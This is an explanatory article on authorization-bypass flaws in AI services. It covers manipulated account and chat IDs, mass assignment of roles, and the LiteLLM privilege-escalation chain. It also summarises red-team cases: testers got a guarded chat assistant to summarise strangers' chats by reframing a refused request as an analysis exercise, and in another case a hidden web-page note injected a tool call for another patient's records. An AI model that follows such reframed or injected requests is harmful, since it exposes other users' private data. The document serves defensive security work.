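# How unchecked request parameters let users bypass authorization in AI platforms

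## How an AI service decides whether to allow a request

When someone uses a chatbot, coding assistant or other AI service, the web page or program on their side, called the client, sends requests over a network to the service's application programming interface (API). Each request contains the user's question and a set of request parameters, or fields, which specify details such as which account the chat belongs to and which model should answer. The client fills in all of these values, but anyone with an account can replace the official client with a short program that sends different ones.

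Many fields in a request are harmless whatever their value, but others determine whose data the service opens or which of its safeguards it applies. If the service acts on one of these fields without checking that the caller may use the value supplied, the result is an authorization bypass. The caller is the user or program whose credential (a password, an access key or a session token) accompanies the request. The service first authenticates the caller, which means establishing who they are. It must then authorize the request by deciding whether that caller may perform a particular action on a particular resource, and it can fail to do this even if it authenticates every caller correctly.

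### One request with five fields

Suppose that Dana is a customer of a company that sells a chat assistant. She owns account 57, and her client sends this invented request:

```
POST /chat
Authorization: (Dana's access key)

{
  "account_id": 57,
  "model": "standard",
  "messages": [
    { "role": "user", "content": "When does my contract end?" }
  ],
  "api_base": "models.example",
  "skip_filter": false
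}
```

The `account_id` determines which saved conversations and documents the service loads before the model answers. The `model` field determines which model is used, and therefore the price and the available abilities; the company may keep some models for customers who pay more. The `role` inside the message labels its author, here Dana; another value would mark the text as an instruction from the company, which a model typically gives more weight. The service forwards the question to the network address in `api_base`, where a model answers it. The company's engineers added `skip_filter`, an internal on/off flag, so they could switch off the content filter during their own tests. The official client always sets it to `false`.

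Dana is authorized for everything in this request. She can bypass authorization if she changes 57 to 58, or `false` to `true`, and the service processes the request without checking whether she is allowed to use the new value.

### The path of the request

A question to a chatbot passes through a lot of ordinary software before it reaches a model. In *LLM in the Middle*, a survey of threats to systems built on large language models (LLMs), Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) describe such a system as a model plus other components, which may include a user interface, APIs, databases and modules that process input and output. They write that these systems inherit the threats that common software faces and add new ones.

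Dana's request starts in the client. The client may check her input, for instance by offering her only the models in her plan, but users can bypass such checks, so they are only a convenience. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that programmers often believe users cannot alter cookies or hidden form fields, although a custom program can alter both.

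The request then goes to the AI gateway, a server that receives model requests, applies keys, budgets and rules, and forwards the requests to model providers. In some products, the application comes first and calls the gateway only when it needs a model. The gateway usually handles authentication by matching the access key to Dana. It can also do some validation, which means checking that a value has an allowed type, form, range and combination with other values. For example, it can check that `account_id` is a whole number and that a model called "standard" exists. It can also handle some authorization, such as checking whether Dana's key may use that model and has budget left.

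The application behind the gateway has information that the gateway often lacks, such as who owns which account. It is therefore the natural place to check whether the caller may use the particular record named in the request (object-level authorization) and whether the caller may set or read a particular field of a record (field-level authorization).

The application then fetches Dana's saved chats and documents, normally with its own database login, which can typically read every customer's rows. MITRE's *CWE-862*, an entry on missing authorization, gives the example of a medical database that may let only one database user access patient records, although each record is meant only for one patient and that patient's doctor. The database's permissions do not include this narrower rule, so the application has to enforce it.

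The model receives nothing until this point, when the application sends it the text that the application has put together. Guardrails, which are filters or instructions meant to block unwanted prompts or answers, are applied to the model's input and output. They are a poor substitute for an access check because they mostly judge wording. For example, a filter for abuse or dangerous advice would not stop a polite summary of somebody else's contract.

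The model may also call tools, such as a search function or a program that reads files. Each call is a new request with its own fields, and it often runs with the service's credentials. The service needs to check again whether the person the model is working for is authorized to make that call.

At every handover along this path, one team may assume that another has already checked the request. MITRE notes that the flaw also commonly arises when software written for a single user is later moved to an environment with many. Software with only one user has no need to check who owns a record.

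### The decision as a function

The whole decision fits in one line:

allow(caller, action, resource, context) → yes or no

For Dana's request, the service should evaluate something like allow(Dana, read, the chats of account 57, an ordinary customer session), and the answer is yes. This shorthand is close to the definition in MITRE's *CWE-863*, the entry on incorrect authorization, which defines authorization as determining whether a user with a given identity can access a given resource, based on the user's privileges and any permissions that apply.

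A service can have a sound authorization rule and still make the wrong decision if the rule's arguments are wrong. The flaw arises when the server takes one of the four arguments from the request without checking it against the credential. MITRE's examples cover all four.

*Caller.* A sample medical program reads the user's role from a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends back. The cookie expires after two hours, but a user can set its value to "Reader", and the program then skips its real role lookup and displays the patient's history.

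One LLM application platform let non-administrators switch apps on and off through certain API endpoints. The platform identified these users but did not restrict that action to administrators.

MITRE's *CWE-285*, the broader entry on improper authorization, gives an example of a missing resource check. Its sample message board requires a valid username and password, but then displays whichever message number the user enters without checking that the message is addressed to that user.

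Some products based their decision on the request's context, using the X-Forwarded-For header, which is supposed to record the network address a request came from. The sender can write anything in that header. Dana's `skip_filter` flag is also a form of context, since setting it amounts to claiming that the request is an internal test.

How a service ties an argument to the credential depends on the argument. The service should take the caller's identity only from the credential. The resource has to come from the request, since only Dana knows which chat she wants to open, so the service must look up whether that chat is hers. Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating identity and resource alike, as though including any identifier in a request were a mistake.

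A service can also wrongly allow a request because an earlier request changed the stored data it checks. In mass assignment, a service writes every field that a client sends into a stored record, including fields that the client should not control. If Dana could add an administrator setting to her own profile this way, the service would read that setting from its own database on her next request, apply its rule correctly, and let her in. MITRE's *CWE-915* covers this fault and identifies the danger as clients modifying attributes that developers intended only for internal use.

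### A valid value can still be forbidden

If Dana sends `account_id` 58, which belongs to another user, the value passes validation because it is a whole number in the right range and an account with that number exists. Validation should accept it, since the owner of account 58 would send the same value. The service can't detect the problem from the number alone, so it has to compare the number with the caller's identity.

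MITRE's *CWE-639* shows how code can validate its input properly and still fail to check authorization. In its example, a web page lists each user's own invoices. When the user picks one, the server converts the invoice number to an integer and passes it to the database as a separate parameter, which is the standard protection against SQL injection (inserting database commands into an input). But only the page restricts users to their own invoices, and the server returns any invoice whose number it receives.

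Checking a user's role isn't enough either. Dana and the owner of account 58 are both ordinary customers, so the rule "customers may read chats" lets each of them read the other's chats. MITRE calls the missing protection horizontal authorization, meaning the separation of users who have the same level of privilege, and cautions that role-based access control may not provide it.

For AI services, it is more helpful to use "validation" for checking a value and "authorization" for checking the caller's right to use it, because a team that hears "validate `account_id`" may well add an integer check and consider the job done. MITRE's entry on improper input validation, CWE-20, uses the term more broadly. It lists many properties that software may need to check, including both correct syntax and ownership. On that reading, failing to notice that 58 belongs to someone else is a validation failure.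 MITRE acknowledges that "input validation" means very different things to different people.

### The confused deputy

Dana gains from an unchecked field because the service has permissions she lacks. The gateway holds a key that the company bought from a model provider. The machine it runs on may have a cloud identity, a kind of account for programs, that gives access to the company's storage. The application's database login gives access to every customer's data. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own greater permissions on behalf of a caller who lacks them.

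MITRE's *CWE-441* illustrates the mechanism with a hardware example. A chip contains a processor running untrusted code, registers that hold secrets, and a controller that copies data. The chip's access rules stop the untrusted code from reading the registers, but the code can instruct the controller to copy the secrets into memory that the code can read. The controller makes the copy under its own identity, which the rules permit. In MITRE's corrected version, the controller passes along the identity of the code that requested the copy, and the chip blocks it.

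Gateways are meant to forward requests, and MITRE counts forwarding as a flaw only when three conditions hold: the intermediary has different access from the requester, the requester cannot reach the target directly, and the requester can produce a request that the intermediary was never meant to forward. An unchecked `api_base` can meet all three. The gateway sits inside the company's network and holds the provider key, while Dana can reach neither the internal machines nor the key. The company meant the gateway to contact only its model provider. If Dana names a different address, the gateway may connect to an internal machine for her or send the provider key to a server she runs. Some services deliberately let customers supply their own model address along with their own key. This removes the risk to the company's key, but customers could still use the gateway to reach machines inside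 the network.

MITRE's formal definition of a confused deputy covers only requests that a product forwards to an outside party. An application that opens account 58 with its own database login is a confused deputy in a looser sense. MITRE acknowledges that this looser sense arguably covers most vulnerabilities involving an active attacker, because the vulnerable program already had permission to do what the attacker made it do. For AI services, the term is most useful as a reminder to ask whose authority the service will use when it acts on a given field.

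### Standard names for these flaws

Advisories usually label a flaw with a CWE number. MITRE released version 5.0 of the CWE catalogue on 28 October 2026. It contains 956 weaknesses, seven of which cover most of this subject. The ranks below come from MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025).

| Entry | What goes wrong | In Dana's request | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
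| CWE-20, improper input validation | The service accepts a value without checking the properties it needs | Any field | 18 |
| CWE-285, improper authorization | The check is absent or wrong (parent of 862 and 863) | Any field | Outside the 25 |
| CWE-862, missing authorization | The service makes no check | `skip_filter`, accepted from anyone | 4 |
| CWE-863, incorrect authorization | The service makes a check that gives the wrong answer | `model`, if a variant spelling gets past the rule | 17 |
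| CWE-639, user-controlled key | A changed identifier opens another user's record | `account_id` | 24 |
| CWE-915, mass assignment | The service stores fields the client should not control | `skip_filter`, saved into Dana's settings | Outside the 25 |
| CWE-918, server-side request forgery (SSRF) | The server sends a request to a destination the caller chose and could not otherwise reach or use | `api_base` | 22 |

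Two analysts could reasonably give the same bug different CWE numbers. MITRE classifies CWE-639 as a type of incorrect authorization, yet the invoice program never checks ownership, and MITRE lists the nearly identical message board as an example of missing authorization. MITRE also discourages using CWE-20 and CWE-285 for individual vulnerabilities because they are so broad.

Between 2024 and 2025, missing authorization (CWE-862) rose from ninth place to fourth in MITRE's ranking of software weaknesses, which is based on how common and how severe the reported flaws are. Some of that rise may come from a change in method, since MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) notes that for 2025 it stopped grouping reports into a smaller set of categories. None of the vulnerabilities counted under CWE-862 in the 2025 ranking appeared in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have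 exploited, compared with four under CWE-863 (incorrect authorization).

OWASP, a software security non-profit, keeps a separate top ten list of security risks for APIs. The 2023 edition was still the latest at the start of 2026, according to the software vendor Axway. API Security Hub's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10?* lists broken object level authorization (BOLA) first, which is the flaw behind the changed `account_id`. Many reports call the same flaw an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). MITRE suspects that IDOR is one part of BOLA but hasn't settled how the two are related.

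None of these weaknesses is specific to AI. MITRE marks missing authorization and SSRF as often prevalent in AI products, but it lists SSRF under *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*, a group of weaknesses that are also common in software without AI.

### Prompt injection is a separate fault

In prompt injection, text from the user or from a document the model reads gets the model to do something the operator did not intend. MITRE lists it separately, as CWE-1427. In principle, an easy way to tell it apart from an unchecked parameter is to replace the model with a simple program that prints whatever records it receives. Prompt injection would no longer work, but Dana's 58 would still open the wrong account, because the application chose the record before the model received any text. *As Strong As Your Weakest Parameter*, the security firm Praetorian's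 account of testing one chat assistant, describes a similar case, in which other users' conversations were exposed despite filters against prompt injection.

Real attacks can combine prompt injection with a missing server-side check. MITRE's *CWE-918* includes a framework for building LLM software in which injected text made the service fetch an address the attacker chose, and the server did not restrict which addresses could be fetched. The message `role` is harder to classify. A service can refuse to let Dana set it, as with any other field, but the harm from a false label depends on how much the label influences the model.

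## Identifiers that open another user's data

Once the server has authenticated Dana, it has to find her saved chats among those of every other customer, and it does this with the number in `account_id`. The database keeps each chat as a row in a table, with a column for the account it belongs to. The server can ask for the matching rows in two ways:

```
chats where account = 57
chats where account = 57 and the account's owner = Dana
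```

For Dana's own account, 57, both queries return the same rows. If she changes 57 to 58, the first query returns a stranger's chats and the second returns nothing. Her login is valid in both cases. A developer who tests the service only with their own account will see no difference between the two queries, so the flaw can go unnoticed.

CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, a joint advisory from American and Australian security agencies, calls such flaws common and hard to prevent outside the development process, because each use case is unique and no simple library or security function removes them. The agencies warn that attackers can exploit these flaws at scale with automated tools. Their examples include a 2019 breach that exposed more than 800 million personal financial files. Harvesting on that scale is easiest when identifiers are sequential, because a program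 can get the next identifier by adding one to the last.

### An assistant that summarised strangers' chats

Praetorian found this flaw in an unnamed company's chat assistant. Requests to the assistant carried a sequential `account_id`. The testers tried every value from 1 to 57, each time asking for a detailed summary of the user's earlier conversations. Because a model's answers vary, they sent the prompt five times per value, or 285 requests in all. The assistant returned summaries of conversations from many accounts, some with the users' names.

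The assistant's guardrails were a filter that scanned incoming prompts for malicious patterns and a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) requiring it to refuse certain requests and protect sensitive information. The assistant declined when the testers asked directly for the conversation history. But when they presented the request as an exercise in analysis, it returned the topics discussed and users' own statements for each account they tried.

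Neither guardrail could determine whose history the assistant was summarising. Praetorian does not publish the server's code, but the behaviour is consistent with the following sequence. The application reads an `account_id` of, say, 23, loads that account's history into the model's context (all the text the model receives before it answers), and adds the tester's question at the end. "Our previous conversations" can then only mean the conversations of account 23. The real owner of that account could send the same words and would be entitled to the answer.

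A stricter guardrail could refuse every request for a summary, but it would also stop customers from reviewing their own chats, and other questions could still return answers from another customer's history. The application has to check that the customer is authorized to access a chat history before it loads any data.

An account number often has an even simpler fix. If each login belongs to one account, the server can identify the account from the login and ignore the number in the request. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization*, a short guide to the OWASP category, recommends taking identifiers from the server's own session data where possible. This does not work for a chat identifier, which has to come from the request and so still needs an ownership check.

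The same check is needed when the model supplies the ID. The security firm Quarkslab describes a medical assistant with a tool that fetches a patient's history by patient ID. A hidden note in a web page instructed the model to fetch the records of patient 2. Quarkslab considers a strong system prompt worthwhile but puts the fix in the tool, which compares the requested ID with that of the logged-in patient. This check works regardless of how the wrong ID got into the request.

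The only account of this case comes from Praetorian, which sells security tests. Praetorian does not describe comparing the summaries with the stored chats, and a model asked to summarise a conversation can invent a plausible one. Five repetitions per account, the names and the users' statements make pure invention less likely. The underlying mistake is also common, and other companies have confirmed it in their own products.

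### What changes when a model delivers the data

An ordinary web application with this flaw returns the other user's record itself, and the same record each time. A chat assistant may instead return a paraphrase, which gives the attacker a less exact copy, possibly with errors, but also makes the defenders' job harder.

A single test proves little. If the assistant refuses once to show another user's data, an ownership check may have blocked the request, or the model may have happened to answer cautiously, and that caution would not reliably protect the data on later attempts.

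This kind of access is also harder to detect. CISA advises organisations to learn what normal traffic looks like, and notes that "forbidden" and "not found" errors (codes 403 and 404) often accompany enumeration, in which someone tries one identifier after another. An assistant like the one Praetorian tested might produce no such errors, because every request ends in a normal reply. A person reading the transcript would see a user asking about their own past conversations. Software that searches outgoing text for exact matches with stored records could also miss a paraphrase.

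The clearest trace would be one access key used with 57 different account numbers. The company could find this pattern only if it logged the `account_id` and credential for each request, not just the prompts and answers.

### Meta AI's guessable prompt numbers

Some AI products leak user data through their servers, without the model being involved. Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, lets logged-in users edit an earlier prompt to generate new text or a new image. Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security testing firm AppSecure, watched his browser's network traffic while editing a prompt and found that Meta's servers gave each prompt and its answer a unique number. When he changed the number, the servers returned another user's prompt and its answer, according to TechCrunch's *Meta fixes bug that could leak users’ AI prompts and generated content* (2025).

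Hodkasia told TechCrunch that the numbers were "easily guessable", so an attacker could have collected prompts in bulk with an automated tool. Meta confirmed that it had fixed the bug and paid him a reward, and said it had found no evidence of abuse. The number of prompts an attacker could have accessed is unknown.

In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1172* (2025), Meta's servers returned stored text without checking who had requested it. The entry's machine-generated classification misleadingly names AI as the main cause.

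### McHire had two separate flaws

*Would you like an IDOR with that?*, published on ian.sh in 2025, describes how the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into McHire, a recruitment site that they say 90% of McDonald's franchisees use. Applicants on the site chat with Olivia, a bot made by Paradox.ai. The researchers first tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed, apparently because the bot was limited to preset replies.

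They then found a login page for Paradox.ai staff and entered "123456" as both username and password. This gave them administrator access to a test restaurant whose employees all worked for Paradox.ai. They had not yet reached any real applicant's data.

To see how the site worked from the restaurant's side, they applied for one of the test restaurant's jobs. The request that fetched their application included a field called `lead_id`, with a value of about 64.2 million. They lowered the number and received another applicant's name and contact details, along with a token for logging in to the applicants' site as that person.

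The weak password and the unchecked `lead_id` were separate flaws, the first in authentication and the second in authorization. According to ian.sh, if Paradox.ai had changed only the password, anyone else with a McHire account and access to an inbox could still have fetched data on other restaurants' applicants. Fixing only the `lead_id` check would have confined an intruder with the weak password to a test restaurant.

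Press accounts tend to conflate the default password with the unchecked identifier, perhaps because the password makes a better story. Communications of the ACM's *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today* mentions both flaws but is mostly about default passwords. It says that with single sign-on (one company-wide login), only McDonald's staff could have reached the data. Even then, any of them could have opened applicants' records across the system.

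Nobody has published a count of the people whose applications were exposed. SecurityWeek's *McDonald’s Chatbot Recruitment Platform Exposed 64 Million Job Applications* puts the figure of 64 million in its headline, and Carroll and Curry write of more than 64 million applicants, but the number closely matches the `lead_id` they saw on their own application.

Paradox.ai disputes that reading in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025). It describes the records as chat interactions and "NOT job applications", and states that most had no link to a candidate and held no candidate's personal information. The researchers downloaded seven records, five of which contained personal details. Seven records, not chosen at random, are far too few to test the company's claim about the rest. The safest reading is that roughly 64 million records were accessible and belonged to a smaller, unknown number of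 people. Paradox.ai confirmed the flaw, patched it and took responsibility.

### Open WebUI accepted other users' chat identifiers

Open WebUI is a free chat interface that organisations run on their own servers. Its chat-completion endpoint, which receives each new message from the client, accepts a chat ID so that the model can continue an existing conversation. Before version 0.9.0, the server checked the caller's access key but did not check whether the caller owned the chat. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2726* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, any user who knew another user's chat ID could continue that person's conversation if both had access to the same model.

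As in Praetorian's case, the private text reached the caller through the model's answers. Any user with an access key could exploit the weakness, even without administrator rights.

The developers added a check that the caller owns the chat or is an administrator. Anyone else now gets a "not found" error, which is better than "forbidden" because "forbidden" would confirm that the chat exists. OSV's *CVE-2026-45349*, which records the same flaw under its CVE number (a public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability), classifies it as CWE-639 (user-controlled key).

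Smaller products have had the same flaw. *CVE-2026-4400* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a chatbot called Millie that showed users' private conversations to anyone who supplied the right conversation ID, without requiring a login. WPScan's *AI Engine < 3.5.5* (2026) describes a chatbot plugin for the website software WordPress. Users with a basic subscriber account could read other people's conversations and take over the stored records.

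### Are random identifiers enough?

A common response to this problem is to replace sequential record numbers with long random identifiers. The usual choice is a universally unique identifier (UUID), a 128-bit value that software can generate without consulting a central register. Version 4, the random kind, uses six bits as fixed labels. The example in IETF's *RFC 9562*, the internet standard for UUIDs, fills the other 122 bits with random data.

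Suppose McHire had given 64 million records identifiers of this kind. The chance that one random guess would match any of them is the number of records divided by the number of possible identifiers:

64,000,000 ÷ 2^122 ≈ (6.4 × 10^7) ÷ (5.3 × 10^36) ≈ 1.2 × 10^-29

If identifiers were random, an attacker would need about 8.3 × 10^28 guesses on average to find a single record, which would take around 2.6 trillion years at a billion guesses per second. A guess at a sequential number normally succeeds if it is below the latest `lead_id`, unless someone has deleted that record. Random identifiers would therefore have made it infeasible to go through McHire's records or Meta's prompts by counting.

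The calculation assumes that the identifiers are random, but not all UUIDs are. Version 1 combines a timestamp, counted in steps of 100 nanoseconds, with a clock value and a number for the machine. Someone who has received one such identifier may be able to copy the clock value and machine number from it. If they also know the second in which another record was created, only ten million possibilities remain, and a program making a thousand guesses per second would try them all in under three hours. Version 7 also begins with a timestamp, but it keeps 74 random bits, which is far too many to search. Even version 4 identifiers can be predictable if the random number generator is weak, and the IETF cautions implementers against assuming that UUIDs are hard to guess.

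Many people can get a chat ID without guessing it, which is the larger weakness. Open WebUI puts the ID in the chat's URL, so it can end up in a browser's history, a screenshot or a server log, and users often paste URLs into messages. Because chat IDs are expected in these places, finding one there wouldn't alarm a security team the way a password would.

A second Open WebUI flaw shows how this happens with random identifiers. The program names uploaded files with UUIDs. Corgea's *Open WebUI* reproduces an advisory that lists places where users could legitimately see the IDs of other people's files: shared chats and channels, shared knowledge bases (collections of documents the model can consult), folder listings, and exported chat histories.

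A field for images in chat messages made those IDs dangerous. The field normally holds a web address or the image itself. Open WebUI treated any other value as a file ID, fetched the file without checking whose it was, and included it in the request to the model. The caller could then ask the model what the file contained. The code that served files directly already checked permissions, but the function that prepared images never received the caller's identity, so it couldn't compare the caller with the file's owner. The advisory proposed passing the caller's identity to that function and checking it there. The finder worked from the source code without running an attack, but NVD's *CVE-2026-54009*, the US government's record, describes the same missing check in versions before 0.9.6.

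The internet standard for UUIDs prohibits using them as "security capabilities", meaning identifiers that grant access to anyone who holds them. One practical reason is that a service can't withdraw an identifier from one person. If an employee copies a project's file IDs and later leaves the project, an ownership check can refuse that person the next day, whereas changing the IDs would break the old ones for everybody.

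CISA and its partner agencies recommend replacing exposed record numbers with UUIDs. In the same document, they repeat the warning against using UUIDs as security capabilities and call for an authorization check on every request for sensitive data. Random identifiers still help if a developer forgets a check, because an attacker can then open only the records whose identifiers have leaked. CodePath, a training organisation that quotes OWASP's guidance on this point, also treats complex identifiers as an extra layer on top of access control.

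Analysts seem less settled on how much the need to know an ID should count when they score a flaw. CVSS, the standard severity system, includes a rating for attack complexity. That rating is low for the Open WebUI chat flaw, although the attacker must know a chat ID. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-70487* (2026) lists it as high for a later flaw in the same program, where the attacker must know a file ID. Other conditions may explain part of the difference.

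That later flaw also shows how hard it is to add ownership checks one at a time. Open WebUI had by then blocked access to other people's files through the image route, but a user could still name another person's file elsewhere in the request, as knowledge for the model to consult, and receive passages from it. The developers fixed this in version 0.11.0.

A server can also check authorization too late. When a user asked Open WebUI to delete a chat, the server first stopped any answer the model was still writing there, and only then checked whether the user was allowed to delete the chat. GitLab's *CVE-2026-70483* (2026) records that users could therefore cut off answers in other people's chats, even though they couldn't delete the chats.

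In another case, the program checked access against a record that the attacker could write. OSV's *CVE-2026-54010* (2026) describes how Open WebUI users could attach any file ID to a message in their own chat, even if they were not allowed to read the file. Once they shared that chat, the program granted them access based on the attachment, so they could read or delete the other person's file.

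## Fields that set the caller's identity, role or permissions

The last Open WebUI flaw arose because users could write to the record that the program checked to decide what they could read. A service also stores each user's role and each access key's permissions, and users can sometimes change those too.

### A profile edit that changes a role

Suppose Dana wants to change her display name. The profile page has one box, for the name, and the official client sends only that field. If she sends the request with her own program, she can add another:

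```
Stored before:  { "user": "Dana", "display_name": "Dana",    "role": "customer" }
Dana sends:     {                 "display_name": "Dana K.", "role": "administrator" }
Stored after:   { "user": "Dana", "display_name": "Dana K.", "role": "administrator" }
```

This flaw, called mass assignment, often starts as a convenience. A developer writes code that copies every field in the request into the stored record instead of naming each one, so the code still works when a colleague adds a field to the record. But if the new field is `role`, every user can now edit it through the profile endpoint, even though that endpoint's code hasn't changed.

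An ownership check doesn't help, because Dana is editing her own record. The server needs field-level authorization that lets Dana and administrators set `display_name` but lets only administrators set `role`. Administrators often change roles through the same endpoint, so the server can't drop `role` from every request and has to check who is sending each one.

The damage also lasts longer than with a changed `account_id`, which affects only the request that contains it. Dana's new role stays in the database until somebody notices, and her later requests look normal.

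### LiteLLM saved the role a user sent

LiteLLM is an open-source AI gateway made by BerriAI. It gives applications a single interface to more than 100 model providers and holds the provider keys. Users authenticate with "virtual keys" that the gateway issues.

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes two flaws that the firm's researcher Fenix Qiao found in how the LiteLLM gateway handled permissions. An ordinary user (`internal_user`) can call models and manage their own keys. An organization administrator (`org_admin`) runs one organization within the gateway, and a proxy administrator (`proxy_admin`) controls the whole gateway.

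The simpler flaw, CVE-2026-47102, was in `/user/update`, the endpoint for editing a user's details. Proxy administrators could edit any account. VulnCheck's *LiteLLM < 1.83.10 Privilege Escalation via User Update* (2026), the CVE record, notes that the endpoint correctly limited other users to their own account but did not limit which fields they could change. The server wrote every field in the request to the database, including `user_role`, so a user could become a proxy administrator, with access to all users, teams, keys, models and past prompts. An endpoint for updating users in bulk had the same flaw.

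VulnCheck classifies this as incorrect authorization (CWE-863). In an assessment added to the record, Red Hat classifies it as mass assignment (CWE-915), which gives developers a better idea of what to fix.

Only someone who could reach the endpoint could exploit the flaw. LiteLLM controls this with a route gate, which first checks whether the caller may use the requested route (the endpoint's path, such as `/user/update`). Organization administrators could reach the endpoint by design, since they manage users. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-47102* confirms that they needed no other flaw. On a gateway shared by several departments or customers, an administrator of one organization could have taken control of all the others.

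BerriAI added field-level checks in version 1.83.10. Red Hat advised operators who could not yet upgrade to restrict both update endpoints to trusted administrators and look for unexpected proxy administrators. That search is also worth doing after an upgrade, because the new checks do not necessarily reverse earlier role changes.

### A list that could restrict or permit

The route gate should have kept ordinary users away from `/user/update`. It failed because of the `allowed_routes` field, which lists routes for an individual key. The list is useful for restricting what a key can do. If Dana writes a script that only queries a model, she can limit the script's key to model calls, so that anyone who steals it can't use it to create more keys.

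LiteLLM consulted this list in two checks, in the following order:

1. *The route gate.* Proxy administrators pass. For anyone else, the gateway looks for the route among those that the caller's role permits. If it isn't there, the gateway looks in the key's own list, and a match there is also enough to pass.
2. *The key check.* If the key's list is empty, the request passes. Otherwise, the route must be in the list.

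For an ordinary user, the two checks gave these results:

| Request | Key's list | Route gate | Key check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a model | Empty | Passes on the role | Passes, no list | Allowed |
| Create a key | Model calls only | Passes on the role | Refuses | Refused |
| Update a user | Empty | Refuses | Not reached | Refused |
| Update a user | User updates | Passes on the key's list | Passes on the key's list | Allowed |

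In the second row, the list works as intended by removing something the role permits, but in the last row it adds something the role forbids.

The fault is easier to see in symbols. Let R be the set of routes that the role permits, K the key's list, and r the requested route:

- Route gate: r is in R, or r is in K
- Key check: K is empty, or r is in K

When K is not empty, both conditions hold exactly when r is in K. R does not affect the result, so the owner's role does not restrict a key that has its own list. If the list could only narrow the key's access, r would have to be in both R and K.

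This mattered more because ordinary users could write the list. When they created a key, the server checked only that the key would belong to them, and stored `allowed_routes` as sent. VulnCheck's *LiteLLM < 1.83.14 Privilege Escalation via API Key Generation* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-47101, reports that the server did not compare the requested routes with the user's own permissions.

Either mistake alone would have been fairly harmless. If the list could only narrow a key's permissions, users who wrote their own lists could at worst have restricted themselves. If only administrators could write the list, they would have granted any extra routes deliberately.

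### Closing every way to write the list

BerriAI needed three sets of changes to fix the problem, because the endpoints for updating a key, regenerating a key and creating one for a service account (used by a program rather than a person) also stored the `allowed_routes` list without checking it. The first set stopped non-administrators from setting the list when they created or updated a key.

The last set also covered a nested field. A team administrator creating a service account's key could list extra routes inside the key's `metadata` and reach endpoints reserved for administrators. The LiteLLM developer yuneng-berri (2026) describes the fix in *Extend caller-permission checks to service-account + tighten raw-body acceptance*. A search for only top-level `allowed_routes` fields would have missed the nested field.

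Ordinary users now choose a preset, such as model calls or read-only access, instead of writing their own list of routes. The server turns the preset into routes and checks them. In yuneng-berri's tests on a running gateway, the gateway rejected even a harmless list from ordinary users, but the preset for the same routes still worked. Miggo's *CVE-2026-47101*, a security vendor's summary of the patches, confirms that only proxy administrators can specify custom routes. Version 1.83.14 was the first with all of these changes.

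The fix mainly restricts who can write the `allowed_routes` list, which can apparently still add access. LiteLLM's current documentation, *Virtual Keys*, explains how a proxy administrator can use the list to let new keys call a spending report, whatever their owners' roles. The owners can't change the list afterwards. The gateway is stricter about external tools, for which the documentation describes the owner's access as "a ceiling, never as a grant". If LiteLLM had treated the owner's role as a ceiling on `allowed_routes` too, users could have written anything in the list without gaining extra access.

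Some field-level rules, such as those for budgets, have to consider the new value as well as the field. By default, LiteLLM lets only administrators change a key's budget, but operators can let owners lower their own spending caps. Even then, only administrators can raise a cap or change the period a budget covers. LiteLLM restricts changes to the period because a new period moves the date on which the key's spending resets.

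### From ordinary user to administrator

Put together, the flaws gave an ordinary user control of the gateway:

1. The user creates a key in their own name, with the user-update route in its list. The server checks the name but not the list.
2. The user sends an update to their own record with that key. The route gate finds the route in the key's list and lets the request through.
3. The update endpoint confirms that the record is the user's own, then saves a new role along with the other fields.
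4. On the user's next request, the gateway reads the role from its own database and skips the route checks, as it does for any proxy administrator.

Obsidian Security traces the whole chain to one assumption, that "someone earlier already checked". The route gate relied on a list in the gateway's own database, but the user had written that list. Several sensitive endpoints relied on the route gate to keep ordinary users out.

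Relying on the gate would have been a mistake for `/user/update` even if the gate had worked, because organization administrators were supposed to get through it and could then have promoted themselves. If BerriAI had fixed only the update endpoint, ordinary users could still have reached other administrator endpoints, including one that let them run code on the server (CVE-2026-40217). Operators who stopped at version 1.83.10 were in roughly that position, because they had the role fix but some ways of writing the list were still open.

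Obsidian Security recommends that each endpoint check whether the caller may perform the specific action, in addition to any route checks. The firm sells security products, but its account can be checked against LiteLLM's public source code and closely matches BerriAI's patches.

LiteLLM has had other related flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-0628* (2025) describes a version that gave view-only users a key with administrator powers when they logged in. Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* reports that `/config/update`, which changes the gateway's settings while it runs, did not check the caller's role, so anyone with a valid key could use it. BerriAI now requires the proxy administrator role for that endpoint.

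### An email address accepted as identity

Throughout the LiteLLM chain, the gateway identified the caller correctly but applied the wrong permissions. A flaw in ServiceNow's software let callers choose which user the system treated them as.

Companies use ServiceNow to run IT support and other internal services, and employees can ask its chatbot, Virtual Agent, for help. As TechInformed explains, the Virtual Agent API connects the chatbot to outside platforms such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, and conversations there can start ServiceNow workflows.

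ServiceNow has to verify that a message from Slack came from Slack and identify the employee who wrote it, but it did neither reliably. It authenticated the outside platform with a shared secret, which ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026) describes as predictable and universal. It identified the employee by email address. Someone with no account could therefore act as an employee by supplying that person's address, without a password or a second login step.

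ServiceNow can reasonably identify an employee by the email address Slack sends, because Slack has already logged the employee in. But the address is reliable only if ServiceNow can verify that Slack sent it. It couldn't, because outsiders could predict the secret used for verification. The address alone doesn't prove who is writing, since colleagues, customers and others may know it.

This is a failure of authentication, so correct authorization rules would not have helped. ServiceNow's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) states that an impersonator could do whatever the real user was entitled to do. According to AppOmni, the security firm that found the flaw, this included triggering AI agents under the stolen identity, even an administrator's (Knowles, 2026, *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*).

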